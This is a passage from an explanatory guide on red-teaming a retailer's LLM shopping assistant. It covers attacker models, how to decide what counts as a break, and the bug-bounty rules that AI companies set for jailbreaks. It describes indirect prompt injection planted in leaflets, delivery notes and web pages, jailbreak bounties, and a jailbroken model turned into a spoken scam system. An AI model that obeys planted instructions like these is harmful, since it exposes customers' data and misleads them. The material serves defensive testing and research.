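Because the retailer rents its model, it also has to check the supplier's terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, covers both businesses that build products on Claude and the people who use those products. It forbids bypassing Anthropic's safeguards by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, such as through jailbreaking or prompt injection, without the company's prior authorisation. The policy allows security testing with the system owner's permission, but this exception appears in the rules on breaking into computers and networks, so it is unclear whether it covers jailbreaking a rented model. A retailer that uses Claude should ask Anthropic for written authorisation before the test.

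Without it, a successful test could interrupt the retailer's business. Anthropic may restrict or suspend access if it suspects a violation, and a suspension could take the live assistant offline if it shares an account with the test copy. A separate account reduces this risk, but the retailer should tell the supplier what the second account is for, because the policy also bans creating multiple accounts to avoid detection.

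Independent researchers, who have no contract with the operator or the supplier, are in a weaker position. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Their evidence comes partly from informal conversations with colleagues, and they withheld most details to protect the researchers' identities. They acknowledge that enforcement was often lax. But the possibility of losing an account may still discourage researchers who need it for their other work.

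Researchers also risk being sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over circumventing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies protect researchers with two voluntary commitments.

A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The company would not be the only judge of good faith. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. A company may be unable to tell research from misuse as it happens, so universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

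One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards, so malicious users would gain nothing. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour but less convincing for the technical one, because an attacker may already have obtained what he wanted by the time an appeal begins. Advance approval deals with this better, but it brings back some of the gatekeeping that the proposal is meant to reduce. A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

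Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws. The bounty accepts indirect prompt injections that make one of OpenAI's agents take a harmful action or leak a user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI runs private campaigns for certain harms. For its bounty on biological risks, OpenAI selects applicants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes permit particular kinds of testing, whereas Longpre and colleagues want protection for research into any behaviour that a usage policy forbids.

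HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties bring claims. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the safe harbour is needed because the US Department of Justice's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

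Clients have to select the AI safe harbour themselves, whereas HackerOne enables its older one, for conventional security research, by default in new programmes. The launch announcement listed Anthropic as a customer without saying that it had adopted the new terms. The AI safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The retailer could use it to invite outsiders to test the shop assistant, but those testers would still need the model supplier's permission for attacks that the supplier's terms forbid.

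## Who the attacker is when the only access is text

The scope of the shop assistant's test covers the input channels (the chat box, uploaded files and delivery notes) but not who might misuse them. The attacker model describes the adversary the testers will imitate, and a failure counts as a break only if that adversary could have caused it. Without an attacker model, two teams could test the same product and reach opposite conclusions because one imagined a bored customer and the other a criminal with a month to work on the attack.

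### The six fields of an attacker model

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers in this area and found that many described the attacker's knowledge and capabilities vaguely or inconsistently. For a text-based feature, it helps to split capabilities into channel, privileges, budget and feedback. Strategy is what the testers choose to do within those limits.

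Here is the model for the customer who wants a refund for boots she has worn for three months:

- Goal: She wants her $140 back, although the 30 days are over.
- Channel: She can type in the chat box, upload files and add delivery notes to her orders.
- Knowledge: She has read the public returns page but has never seen the system prompt.
- Privileges: She can sign in as herself and look up her own orders.
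- Budget: She has one account and one evening, enough for about 200 messages.
- Feedback: She sees each answer, but not which rule or filter produced it.

Apruzzese and colleagues want each field to cover the whole system. An attacker who knows everything about a model but nothing about the software that prepares its input has only limited knowledge of the product.

Papers call an attacker "white-box" if he can see inside the model and "black-box" if he can't. These terms are too vague to specify what he knows, since only some papers assume that a white-box attacker also knows the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend describing the attacker's knowledge of each component as perfect, limited or zero. For example, the boot customer has limited knowledge of the returns policy and zero knowledge of the filters.

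### A formal statement

Once the fields are filled in, the retailer can state exactly what it wants the test to check. Let P be a property the feature should have, such as "the assistant never promises a refund outside the returns policy". Let A be the set of strategies the attacker model allows, and b the budget. A strategy is a complete plan for what to write and where, including how to react to each possible reply. The feature meets P to level ε if

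max over a in A of Pr(a violates P within b) ≤ ε

In words, even the most successful allowed strategy violates the property before the budget runs out with probability at most ε. The bound is probabilistic because the model's answers vary between runs. It applies to the whole budget rather than a single message, so it includes an attacker's retries.

The formula uses the maximum because an attacker tries to find the strategy that works best. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless in security, since an adversary looks for the few that still work. The 99% is an average over a particular collection of attacks, and the attacker can use others.

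The choice of A can change the verdict on the same product. Suppose the retailer sets ε at 5% and the budget at 200 messages. The figures below are invented.

| Strategies in A | Highest probability of a forbidden promise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the refund and argue, but tell the truth | 0.4% | Meets the property |
| The same, plus lies about the order or about who is writing | 3% | Meets the property |
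| The same, plus uploaded documents that the customer wrote herself | 15% | Fails |

Each row includes all the strategies of the row above, so the highest probability can rise but never fall from one row to the next. The same is true when the budget grows. If the retailer switches off file uploads, the third row no longer applies and the assistant meets the property again, even though the model and system prompt haven't changed. A claim that the assistant "passed its red-team test" therefore means little unless the retailer also states A, b and ε.

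A red team can try only some of the strategies in A. One strategy that succeeds too often is enough to show that the feature fails, but a better strategy may still exist even if every attempt is unsuccessful.

### Five people who write to the shop assistant

The retailer needs more than one attacker model because people write to the assistant for different reasons.

An ordinary customer isn't trying to break anything. She asks about a late parcel, leaves out the order date, and mixes up two purchases. She doesn't check the answer, so a false one can hurt her.

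A customer who is after money knows what she wants and can tell when she is getting closer. A written promise may be enough, since she can show it to an employee later. If several friends try the same thing, they can share what worked.

A third customer wants content that the model's developer forbids. He has little interest in shopping and may have chosen the shop's assistant because it is free and doesn't require an account with an AI company. He only needs the assistant to produce that content, so he can succeed without access to order records.

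An insider has account privileges or knowledge that customers lack. Suppose a warehouse worker has read the system prompt and can edit the delivery notes on any order. Because the model reads those notes, she can put text into other people's conversations with the assistant. Under the one-page scope, the testers have only customer accounts, so they can't act as this insider unless the retailer adds a staff login.

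The outsider never uses the text box. He plants instructions in a warranty leaflet, puts it online and waits for customers to upload it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that planted instructions may take effect without direct input from the user, for instance if a feature processes documents automatically. The shop assistant reads a leaflet only after a customer uploads it, so the outsider's attack is slower than it would be with automatic processing.

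The outsider's main weakness is that he can't see the answer, which appears on someone else's screen. But he can open his own account, upload drafts of the leaflet and publish the version that works. A team that plays the outsider should therefore have a customer account for testing, even though the final attack doesn't use one.

The table shows who could bear the harm in each case. The entries are possibilities to test for.

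| Who writes the text | Harm to the customer in the chat | Harm to other people | Harm to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | She relies on a wrong return date and misses the real one | She mistypes an order number and sees a stranger's address | Staff have to settle a dispute over a promise nobody approved |
| Customer after money | None, since she gains | She obtains another customer's order details and claims that refund too | It pays refunds it doesn't owe |
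| Customer after forbidden content | He follows dangerous advice | He uses the text to insult or deceive someone | Screenshots embarrass it, and the model's supplier may suspend its account |
| Warehouse worker | An edited note makes the assistant give a false answer | A customer's address reaches a person she is avoiding | A friend of the worker gets an unjustified refund |
| Author of the leaflet | The assistant repeats a false warranty term or shows a malicious link | Everyone else who uploads the leaflet gets the same answer | Customers blame it for what the leaflet caused |

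The retailer's options after an attack also depend on who wrote it. The retailer can close the account of a customer who typed the attack herself. But if a customer uploaded a leaflet containing someone else's attack, closing her account punishes the victim and leaves the attacker free to try again.

### Why text-only access is not weak access

A text box gives an attacker several advantages that a locked server doesn't, even though a person who can only type seems poorly equipped compared with someone who has stolen a password.

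Retrying takes little effort. A customer who sends one message every 20 seconds can make 540 attempts in three hours. An employee on the phone would become suspicious long before the last attempt, but the assistant answers it as readily as the first.

The attacker can also learn from every reply. If the assistant explains that refunds above $100 need staff approval, the customer has learned a rule that she couldn't find on the returns page. She can then change one detail of her request at a time and see how the reply changes.

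A contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed shows how much feedback can help an attacker. In 2021, contestants had six weeks to alter ten phishing pages (pages that imitate a trusted website to steal passwords) so that seven automatic detectors would miss them. The pages still had to look the same in a browser. Contestants couldn't see how the detectors worked, but after each query a detector returned the probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

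The number of queries was a poor measure of the work involved. The winning team of two people waited to see how others were doing before making its last submission on the final day, and it relied on expert changes to the pages' code. The team with 608 queries was a single person who finished on day 12. The team with almost 10,000 had probably automated the job and spent little human effort. An attacker model should therefore state time and skill as well as the number of messages. The contest figures don't carry over to chatbots, which reply in sentences rather than scores, but they show that an outsider who can't see inside the system can succeed with resources that a determined customer could have.

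If the retailer blocks an account, the attacker may be able to open another with a new email address. A limit of 50 messages per account therefore restricts the attacker only if new accounts are hard to get.

Finally, the attacker needs no code, and someone with no technical training can copy a jailbreak from an online forum. Many academic attacks compute gradients, using a model's internal numbers to work out which small change to the input will push the output in the desired direction. This normally requires a lot of computing and full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that basic methods often worked just as well and sometimes better. They add that jailbreaks written by hand circulate much more widely on online forums than the strings of characters that gradient methods produce.

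Operators can take some of these advantages away. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers. The first looks for automated traffic, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him, and the system may respond differently to the same input another time. The shop assistant could likewise slow down accounts that send many similar messages and give the same short refusal whatever the cause. But that refusal wouldn't tell an honest customer why she can't have her refund.

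### What real attackers did to a phishing detector

Attackers outside the laboratory also prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then turned to a security company whose detector uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022, the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for human analysts to check. These pages imitated the 40 websites that phishers targeted most. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots, looking for pages that someone might have designed to fool the classifier. They stopped when they had found 100, after looking at about 4,600. Most of the others had confused the detector by accident,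 for example because they used a logo that it hadn't seen in training.

The 100 pages relied on tricks that anyone with an image editor could manage. Some pages used more than one.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped image | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
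| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masked parts | 3 |

Phishers have used several of these techniques for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers had little reason to use anything more elaborate.

Nobody can tell for certain from a screenshot whether its maker guessed or calculated. At a conference in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample came only from pages the detector couldn't classify confidently, so it would miss any attack good enough to make the detector confidently accept a page. The study also concerns images in 2022 rather than conversations with a language model. It justifies testing the simple attacks first, which Microsoft's experience with language models supports too, but it can't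 show that elaborate attacks never happen.

### Who attacks deployed assistants

The most recent evidence on language models comes from companies that searched the web for planted instructions. In 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion web pages each month. Google searched the pages for phrases typical of such instructions, used its Gemini model to assess whether the text seemed out of place, and had people check the results. Without the last two steps, most hits would have been articles about prompt injection.

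Some of the writers were pranksters who wanted AI assistants to change their tone. Some website owners wanted summaries to include useful context, and others wanted AI systems to stay away. One page tried to lure AI systems to a text that never finished loading. Other writers wanted assistants to recommend their business. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and most were crude. It also found some instructions to delete a user's files, but thought they were unlikely to work.

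The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search could miss instructions with unusual wording.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more serious intentions in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). It found web pages with instructions to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to the attacker's account. Another site included a message to automated recruiters that its owner was extremely qualified. A scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, which Unit 42 believes is the first reported case of its kind.

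Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now using such instructions as a weapon, whereas Google calls their efforts experiments. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Unit 42 rates severity by what the writer intended. A line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical even if no system ever obeyed it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad reviewer. It also sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in people taking them seriously.

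A third company, Forcepoint, also looked for planted instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. People may instead have copied the templates from one another, as they do with jailbreaks.

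This evidence is thin for the retailer. It covers text on public web pages, not attacks that customers type into a support assistant. Operators' own chat logs record those attacks, but operators have little reason to publish them. The evidence also counts attempts rather than victims. Still, it suggests that the author of the warranty leaflet may well be a manufacturer who wants the assistant to recommend its boots, rather than a data thief.

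### Whether an honest user belongs in an attacker model

Sinha and colleagues call the imitation of adversaries "the defining feature of red-teaming". An honest customer isn't an adversary, because she has no goal that conflicts with the retailer's and doesn't search for weaknesses. Most of the six fields are therefore empty for her. Ordinary quality testing, with a large set of typical questions, can find the problems she runs into more cheaply than a team of attackers.

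Microsoft's red team includes users who mean no harm, since its scheme for describing an attack doesn't assume bad intent. Facebook's four layers of defense offer some support for this. If the first three work well, Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the fourth, the content layer, to come from real users on a small scale. An operator who prepared only for criminals would then miss the source of most of those violations.

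Much of the disagreement disappears if the retailer measures the two cases differently. For an attacker, the formula takes the maximum over all allowed strategies. An honest customer doesn't look for the maximum, so the relevant figure is the average over the conversations that customers normally have:

Pr(P is violated in a conversation drawn from D) ≤ δ

Here D stands for the normal mix of conversations, and δ is the rate of failure the retailer will tolerate. Suppose the assistant has 20,000 conversations a month and invents a return period in 0.1% of them. It would then misinform 20 customers a month without any attacker.

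The assistant might resist every cheat the team can imagine and still misinform those 20 people, or it might answer every honest customer correctly and give in to one carefully built lie. The test should therefore include the honest customer, but in a separate model with its own measure. Testers can play her to find out which kinds of question confuse the assistant. They shouldn't use their own conversations to estimate how often it misinforms customers, because they are looking for errors and will find more of them than she does.

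### Whether a jailbreak matters if the content is a web search away

Sinha and colleagues pass on the complaint that jailbreak researchers seldom check what a web search would have found. This check matters because an attacker takes the easier route. If a search engine gives him the same instructions in ten seconds, he gains nothing by spending an evening jailbreaking the shop assistant, and preventing the jailbreak protects nobody. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly accept that small models may not need testing on subjects such as chemical weapons, because they probably have only rudimentary knowledge of them.

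The argument works best for a fixed piece of text and is weaker when the model does something a page can't do. In one operation, Microsoft's testers examined whether a language model could run scams. They got past its refusals, gave it information about methods of persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A search engine can find descriptions of scams, but it can't talk to a thousand people at once. The operation was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how many people would have fallen for the scam.

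A fair test would give two groups of people the same task, one group with the jailbroken feature and the other with only a search engine. The difference in their results would show what the jailbreak adds. This is far too much work for every jailbreak, but a tester can at least spend ten minutes searching for the same information before rating a finding as serious.

A jailbreak can harm the retailer even if it gives the attacker nothing new. Racist jokes are easy to find elsewhere, but a screenshot of the retailer's assistant producing them still does damage because the retailer's name is on it. In such cases, the report should describe the harm as embarrassment and not suggest that the assistant has made anyone more dangerous.

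For the shop assistant, the objection applies only to a customer who wants forbidden content. A search engine won't produce another customer's address, the service key or a written promise of a $140 refund, so an attacker who wants any of these still has a reason to try the text box.

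## Deciding what counts as a break

After the retailer and the red team have described the attackers, they must agree on which outputs count as breaks. Suppose the retailer requires only that the shop assistant "answer helpfully", and a tester gets it to write a poem about boots. Nobody can say whether this surprising output is a failure, because some customers might find a poem helpful. A team could report hundreds of such surprises without giving the retailer anything to repair. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that nobody can show that a language model violates its designers' intentions unless the designers have stated them.

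### A five-part test

The red team can use five conditions to tell a break from an odd answer:

1. Stated property: Before the test, the retailer wrote down what the assistant must or must not do.
2. Permitted attacker: Someone covered by the attacker model could have done what the tester did.
3. Identified input: The tester can point to the text that caused the violation, which disappears or becomes much rarer without that text.
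4. Outside consequence: Something changes beyond the transcript (the record of the conversation), such as a payment or who knows a customer's address.
5. Stated rate: The tester reports how many times they tried the input and how many attempts ended in a violation.

For example, the retailer has stated that the assistant never promises a refund outside the returns policy. A tester plays the customer with the worn boots and falsely claims that an employee has already approved her refund. In 200 separate conversations, the assistant promises the refund 12 times. In another 200 without the false claim, it never does. These invented results meet every condition for a break except possibly the outside consequence, because the scope excludes the staff who would decide whether to pay the refund.

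People disagree most about whether a break needs an outside consequence, but they also dispute some of the other conditions. Requiring a break to violate a stated property can exclude harms that nobody foresaw. For example, the assistant might give a customer dangerous advice about an infected blister when the retailer has no rule about medical advice. The team should still report it, so that the retailer can add a rule and the team can test it by repeating the attack.

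The condition about the attacker excludes failures that honest customers encounter, which need the separate failure rate described in the previous section. McGregor and colleagues mention two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented. Nobody had attacked the chatbots, but the false citations harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts.

People also disagree about how often an attack must succeed to count as a break. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a success rate of at least 50%, which keeps out reports that staff can't reproduce. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when a reported attack fails for staff, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts. But an attack that rarely works can still affect many people. If a hidden line in a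 warranty leaflet works 3% of the time and 1,000 customers upload the leaflet, about 30 of them will get a manipulated answer. Reporting the success rate and the number of attempts is better than setting a threshold that discards such findings.

### Judging a model against its documentation

The organisers of the 2024 red-teaming exercise at DEF CON tested OLMo, a general-purpose model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screens for harmful requests and answers. They needed a stated property to test against, which is harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a shop's model. They used the model card, which describes what a model is for and how it should behave, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious to be true so that participants would have something to disprove.

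Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. The judges considered whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the model card. The software logged every prompt and output, so nobody could hide the attempts that produced acceptable outputs.

Each report was a small scientific argument that took time to check, and the judges fully reviewed only those that passed quicker checks. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic flaw. One security engineer kept submitting single prompts that got past the safeguards. To encourage people like him, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for the $50 awards, and by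 the end of the first day the judges had stopped accepting single jailbreaks. The engineer was frustrated but learned to demonstrate broader failures, and he left with $2,350.

According to its model card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, which seemed to include legal advice. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up. The judges accepted this as a flaw, and the card now rules out legal advice.

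This outcome also shows a weakness of judging a model by its documentation. The developer removed the contradiction by changing the model card, but OLMo could still give invented legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect the new wording to protect responsible users, which is plausible for engineers who read a model card before building a product, but it wouldn't help the retailer's customers. The retailer could put "answers may be wrong" below the chat box and then claim that no false answer contradicts its documentation, but a customer who relied on one would still miss her return deadline.

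The stated property should therefore describe what customers need from the assistant, and the retailer shouldn't weaken it to make a finding disappear. McGregor and colleagues distinguish two ways of writing it. Denylisting permits every use except those the developer has found to be unsafe, such as legal advice. Allowlisting permits only the uses it names. McGregor and colleagues expect most developers to need some of both. The retailer can rely mainly on allowlisting, because orders, returns, deliveries and warranties are nearly all the uses it needs to permit.

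The property also has to cover the whole feature. While processing the reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and the participants had no way of knowing.

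### Microsoft's severity classification

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in Microsoft's products, has a classification for AI systems that rates a prompt injection mainly by its security impact, but also by how easy the attack is. An injection is "Critical" if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or to perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click a link, the rating is "Important". By this standard, a leaflet that sent a customer's order details to its author would probably be "Important", since the customer has to upload it first.

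The reasoning goes back to the 2023 version. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains that the ability to insert text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Microsoft also excluded attacks that affected only the attacker, and rated attacks as more severe if they changed what other users saw or influenced decisions about those users. For attacks that alter an otherwise valid input, the tester had to show that the alteration consistently caused errors and affected security, not just that it produced a wrong answer.

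Microsoft assesses problems with content separately. Staff decide whether a report is in scope for investigation but don't rate its severity. They consider how detailed the response is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system. The categories include hate speech, self-harm, chemical weapons and "information integrity", which covers false or misleading content created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding. If the shop assistant mistakenly tells one customer that she has 60 days to return her boots, nobody intended to deceive her and the public isn't involved, so one of the retailer's most likely failures has no obvious place in either half of the classification.

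Microsoft no longer counts extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. The 2023 version of its classification listed it as one, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. Extracting what another user typed is still a vulnerability, and Microsoft rates it "Important" if the text is confidential.

The ratings affect what researchers earn. In late 2024, Microsoft paid $4,000 to $30,000 for "Critical" and "Important" flaws in its Copilot assistant, and typically nothing for answers that were merely inaccurate or offensive.

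### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay for

Other large AI companies have similar bounty rules. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the company gives rude language and easily searchable information as examples of what it won't reward. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the general bounty policy it published in May 2026. Google left jailbreaks and prompt injections out of the AI programme it launched in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But the programme pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products, so Google apparently cares more about an attack's effect on the victim than about the technique.

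Google had already given three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They usually affect only the user's own session, so their impact on other people is hard to assess. Staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because only the first person to report a flaw gets the reward. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, and preventing them all may be infeasible. Google still acknowledged that jailbreaks do harm.

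Two of the companies pay well for jailbreaks in special programmes with much narrower rules. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak has to extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic shares with accepted participants. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the programme's biological and chemical safety questions. A fixed set of questions solves much of the problem the DEF CON judges faced, because everyone knows in advance what counts as success and one clever exchange isn't enough. For comparison, 0DIN, a bounty programme that covers models from several companies, lists $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's safeguards.

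None of the three companies treats false statements as ordinary bounty findings. Anthropic's policy excludes hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports the same exclusion at Google. OpenAI (2025) doesn't assign CVE numbers to hallucinations. Its earlier security bounty, hosted by Bugcrowd, excluded them and all other issues with the content of responses unless a report showed a directly verifiable effect on security. The companies usually direct such reports to other channels, such as a feedback button or an email address. A researcher who found the 60-day error in one of their products could report it but could expect no reward.

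The rules are less clear about system prompts. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which applied to AI products before the new programme, accepted system prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's safety bounty mentions system prompts, but OpenAI's accepts flaws that expose the company's proprietary information, which might include them. Google's older rule would suit the retailer best, because a prompt that repeats the public returns policy is hardly a secret, while one that contains the service key would give an attacker access to every order.

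### A study of 264 vendors

These exclusions are common across the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They chose the vendors from Gartner product lists and looked for their policies on websites, bounty platforms and search engines. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). The other 168 had a policy or at least a contact address, but only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

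The researchers divided the AI-related text into 422 passages and classified them by topic. To check that the categories were clear, two of them independently classified the same 100 passages. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also counted how often the policies explicitly included or excluded each type of vulnerability. These are some of the results:

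| Type of vulnerability | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept reports of flaws that they describe as a loss of security, such as access to data, but often reject reports of flaws that they describe by what the model wrote. Eight vendors excluded reports for lacking a demonstrable impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Slack similarly called a reported weakness in its AI assistant "intended behavior". Five vendors objected that the failures weren't reproducible, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they couldn't fix the flaw directly.

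The numbers are small. The categories also overlap, since a prompt injection that exposes customer records also counts as access to data. Written policies don't always match practice. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI.

They also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of all vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident database depends heavily on news coverage, which probably exaggerates the share of offensive and false content, because such content is visible and journalists like to write about it, while data theft may never become public. Even so, a vendor that considers only security effects will ignore a large share of what the public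 complains about.

The retailer wouldn't have been in the sample, because Piao and colleagues left out companies that merely install a chatbot on their websites. Their preliminary look at smaller vendors that use ready-made AI components suggests that these vendors have not yet adopted rules for AI flaws, so the retailer will probably have to write its own.

### Judging by output or by consequence

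The retailer could judge breaks by the assistant's output, counting any answer that violates a stated property, whatever happened next. The main argument for this rule is that a feature that answers in text does much of its harm through text. A customer who believes a false return date loses the price of her boots, even though no one has stolen data or broken into a system. The output rule also lets testers identify a break from the transcript, without payment records or knowledge of what the customer did later.

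Counting single jailbreaks as breaks brings in a large number of reports. The DEF CON judges saw how quickly people can produce them once each one earns money, and Google couldn't find a fair way to remove duplicates. The judges also struggled to decide which outputs were harmful. That sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information and sometimes on the country, since a picture of a religious figure may be illegal in one place and celebrated in another.

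The alternative is to judge an attack by its consequences. The bounty programmes count an attack if it exposes data, causes an unauthorised action or does similar damage to someone other than the attacker. With this rule, engineers can check whether a record left the database, and they know what a repair has to prevent. The cause matters less because, as Piao and colleagues point out, a leak of customer data needs fixing whether the attacker used a prompt injection or a conventional attack on the database.

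Google's first year of AI bounties suggests that such a rule is workable. About one in six of the more than 140 reports led a product team to reduce the risk, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounty programmes. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful answers the exclusions left out.

The consequence rule also doesn't account for future changes. A false promise may have no effect while staff approve every large refund, but the same promise would become expensive if the retailer later let the assistant issue refunds itself. A team that had discarded the finding would have to discover it again.

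The table applies both rules to eight possible outputs. It assumes that the retailer has told the assistant to stick to shopping, remain polite, follow the returns policy, keep its system prompt and other customers' data private, and ignore instructions in files.

| Output | Output rule | Consequence rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pancake recipe | Break | No break | It is off the subject, but nobody is worse off |
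| An insult that the customer tricked it into writing | Break | No break | Only the person who wanted the insult sees it |
| A statement to an honest customer that she has 60 days to return her boots | Break | No break | No data or money moves, but she may miss the deadline |
| A promise to refund $140 for boots worn for three months | Break | No break unless the retailer pays | The software blocks the payment until staff approve it |
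| The system prompt, with no secrets in it | Break | No break | The attacker learns the rules but gains no access |
| An invented string that looks like the service key | No break | No break | It matches neither the key nor a canary |
| Another customer's address | Break | Break | Private data reaches a stranger |
| A scam link that a leaflet's author placed in a warranty answer | Break | Break if the tester shows what the link can do | The harm reaches someone other than the attacker |

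The consequence rule saves the retailer work on the recipe, the insult and the harmless system prompt. These can go into a separate list without a severity rating, as Microsoft does with content reports. The retailer may still want to fix the insult quickly if it fears screenshots.

The rule is wrong about the 60 days and the promised refund. A customer can reasonably act on either statement, and the retailer may have to pay for it, as Air Canada did after its chatbot misinformed a passenger. The retailer can fix the rule by counting a reader's reasonable decision as an outside consequence. The tester would then have to describe what the customer would do because of the answer and what it would cost her or the retailer. The tester could say that the 60-day answer would lead her to keep the boots too long and lose $140, but would have no such decision or loss to describe for the recipe.

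Applying this wider rule takes more judgement than checking a database, and testers will sometimes disagree about what is reasonable. But it rules out most reports of sentences that are merely odd, because testers usually can't describe a harmful decision that such a sentence would lead to.

### Why the standard severity score fits poorly

The retailer also has to decide which breaks to repair first. For conventional software, security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an assessor rates how hard the attack is, including whether it works over a network, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do anything. The assessor also rates three kinds of loss as none, low or high: confidentiality (secret data gets out), integrity (someone alters data without permission) and availability (the system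 stops working). A formula combines these ratings into the score.

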